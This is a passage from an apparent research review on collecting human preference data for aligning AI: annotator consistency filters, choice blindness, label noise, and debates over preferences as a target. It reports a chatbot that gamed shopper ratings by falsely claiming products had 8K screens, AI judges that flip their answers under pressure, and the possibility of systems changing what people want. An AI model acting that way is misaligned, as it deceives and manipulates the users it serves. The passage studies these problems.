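The ratio can penalise careful annotators. Suppose two people rate a mild, a moderate and a severe request on each of two themes.

| | Weapons: mild, moderate, severe | Privacy: mild, moderate, severe |
|---|---|---|
| Judges by topic | 80, 80, 80 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Judges each request | 20, 50, 90 | 20, 50, 90 |

The person who judges by topic has a ratio of zero, which Ghafouri and colleagues would take as a sign of stable preferences. The person who judges each request has a ratio above 1, so the filter would discard her. Li and colleagues used an AI model to write requests at 11 levels of harm, so an attentive annotator's ratings ought to vary within a theme. The data don't show how many discarded annotators were like her, but the ratio can't be used to distinguish her from someone who answers at random.

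The filter also tends to remove the more permissive annotators, because those with high ratios tended to rate requests as less harmful (a strong correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that strict annotators treat whole topics as dangerous, which would lower their ratios. Either way, an AI system trained on the filtered ratings would refuse more requests.

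The filter doesn't single out a demographic group, because age, education, politics and personality barely predicted an annotator's ratio. Li and colleagues found that men and annotators who were more educated or liberal gave lower harm ratings, but these and other traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. A developer who checked only the demographic balance of the remaining annotators could therefore miss that the filter had changed the mix of views.

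People can choose consistently and still choose badly, like the man in Rubinstein and Salant's example who always picks what makes him miserable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every consistency test while answering different questions.

Repeating an identical comparison is a better test than the ratio because the answers stay the same, but a person who changes her mind may still have noticed something new. One PRISM participant scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time. She could reasonably have found the reply balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other, and discarding her would hide that. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

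### When annotators don't notice that their choice has changed

In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one they rejected and see whether the person notices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 online workers. Each worker chose the better of two AI answers in 20 comparisons. After four of these choices, Wu presented the rejected answer as the worker's choice on the next page and asked them to justify it.

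Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

In 69 of the unreported swaps, the written reasons matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so we can't conclude that 91 per cent of choices were empty. Only 42 justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer, and most of the rest were too vague to tell. The page showed one answer without a label, so some people may have forgotten which they had picked or assumed that the website was right. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't rely on annotators to catch recording errors, or on their explanations to prove that a preference is real. More worrying for the comparisons themselves, participants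 agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

Wu separately tested how wrong labels affect reward models by randomly reversing some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons. In a small model, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong. In a larger model, the gap halved at 33 per cent. Yet the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 4.5 percentage points when 30 per cent of labels were wrong.

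The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain why accuracy holds up. If an answer should win 80 per cent of comparisons and a share s of labels flips at random, the recorded share is

0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s.

With s = 0.3, this is 62 per cent. The better answer still scores higher, so accuracy needn't change, but its lead falls from 1.39 to 0.49. A developer who monitors only accuracy can therefore miss most of the damage. When half the labels were wrong, using the reward model to choose among 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random, although the model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising with the number of answers available.

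Errors on close comparisons were especially harmful. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If people are least consistent on close comparisons, tests that reverse labels at random understate the harm. But Wu reversed these labels himself, so the results show the effect of wrong labels, but not how common they are.

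AI judges had a different weakness. Wu falsely told 15 models, all since surpassed by newer ones, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error. But when he stated their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91 per cent of the time.

### Telling an AI agent what you want, or showing it

If people can't reliably explain their choices, they may also struggle to write instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The agent's choices could determine their bonuses, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Both then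 predicted that person's choices in 13 new pairs.

| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote from those choices | 73% |

Choices were a slightly better guide than written instructions. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided the choices weren't easy. The problem seems to lie in people's writing rather than in written instructions generally, since instructions written by AI did almost as well as the choices.

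The people who gained most from showing their choices were those who departed most from expected utility theory. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so the theory requires the same preference in both. Ellis and Huang gave people four opportunities to show patterns like this. Choices and instructions worked about equally well for people who never did, but choices were better by about seven percentage points for those who did so all four times, perhaps because such preferences are harder to put into words.

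Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent of people picked the agent that worked better for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

The experiment measures how well an agent copies people, even when copying them doesn't serve them well. If someone's lottery choices contain a mistake, an agent that repeats it scores higher. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases in which people's words and choices differ, for example because of impatience. An agent that learned from the smoker's choices on evenings with coffee would buy her cigarettes, while one that followed her written instructions might not. When choices and instructions conflicted in the lottery experiment, which one an agent given both followed depended partly on the model. It followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time with Claude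 and 49 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences?

All of these methods treat human preferences as the target and argue about how to measure them. One reason to accept that target is that people usually know more about their own lives than a developer does. There is also a formal argument, based on a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences fit a utility function, that an AI system also maximises expected utility, and that everyone shares the same beliefs. If the system must prefer x to y whenever everyone does, then its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

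U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it assumes complete, consistent preferences, which many of the people in these experiments don't seem to have.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the basic target. The paper argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a record of the choice alone leaves out what a system would need to know to act well in a new situation. People may also be unable to weigh some of their values against each other. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may rank neither option above the other and still not be indifferent between them.

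Defenders of preferences can reply that if preferences come from values, a good record of preferences will still reflect those values. They can also point to the lottery experiment, which suggests that choices can convey more than people manage to write down. They can allow incomplete rankings, as P* does, or aim for what people would want if they were better informed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences solve part of the problem. But people's values can change through a new way of life, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, and then neither the old nor the new preferences are necessarily better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that satisfying people's preferences isn't a sufficient test of an AI system, because a system could pass by changing what people want.

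Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would recognise that some choices are hard, and help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. The researchers point out that annotators who follow guidelines on helpfulness and harmlessness already judge answers against a standard, even though developers call the results "preferences".

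The bakery comparisons can count differently under the two views. Suppose an annotator who enjoys encouragement and understands both answers chooses A. If the developer wants to know which answer people would rather receive, she has made no mistake. If the developer wants to know which answer a good adviser would give, her enjoyment is irrelevant, and the developer could reject her choice for ignoring the costs.

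This gives developers clearer grounds for correcting annotators, but somebody has to set the standard and other people have to apply it, and their judgments can be unstable too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which rewording the guidelines reduced agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that negotiators with bad values may agree on bad standards. It proposes first setting a minimum that no agreement could override, but somebody would have to set that minimum too.

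The disagreement matters most for a general assistant that advises someone for years, and less for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward model can work well for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against quality.

### What further data could settle

Developers can improve their data without settling this dispute. They should keep the original record and exclude a comparison from training only when they have evidence that something went wrong when the person made it, such as a failed attention check or an answer that didn't load. If the only problem is that comparisons are inconsistent, developers should ask again. Additional data would also help explain why judgments conflict.

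| Extra data | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The same comparison, repeated | Whether people disagree with one another or waver | Which of a person's two choices is better for her |
| The same question in different words | Whether wording changes the choice | Which wording to trust |
| Judgments after people have used an answer | Whether their opinion of it lasts | Whether the later opinion is wiser |
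| Menus of three or more answers | Whether a choice depends on what else is on offer | Whether the extra answer informed or distracted people |
| Reasons and definitions | Whether annotators mean the same thing by "helpful" | Which meaning the developer should use |

Cost is an obvious objection, but Ghafouri and colleagues, like Saravanan and colleagues, suggest repeating only a small share of the items.

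Delayed judgments are promising because people often rate advice before they know how it turns out. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser tool that asked people to rate an AI conversation when it ended and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 follow-up ratings. When they changed their trust rating for an answer, they usually lowered it, often after checking other sources. The study is too small to show how common this is, and the researchers don't say which rating is correct.

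*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested training on each kind of judgment. AI models played shoppers who asked a chatbot about products and then rated it. Training on immediate ratings raised the shoppers' satisfaction but made their purchases worse. For example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. When the shoppers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the chatbot, training improved both their ratings and their purchases. The researchers could tell which ratings were better because they had defined a good purchase in advance as the cheapest product that met the shopper's stated requirement.

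A good answer to the bakery question is harder to define. Annotators who learn that the bakery failed will probably favour the answer about costs, and those who learn that it thrived may favour encouragement, although the advice was the same. Showing them how often new bakeries fail would be fairer than showing them one outcome. Some might still want the encouraging answer after seeing those figures. More comparisons could show how many people feel that way, but not whether an assistant should give them the answer they want.
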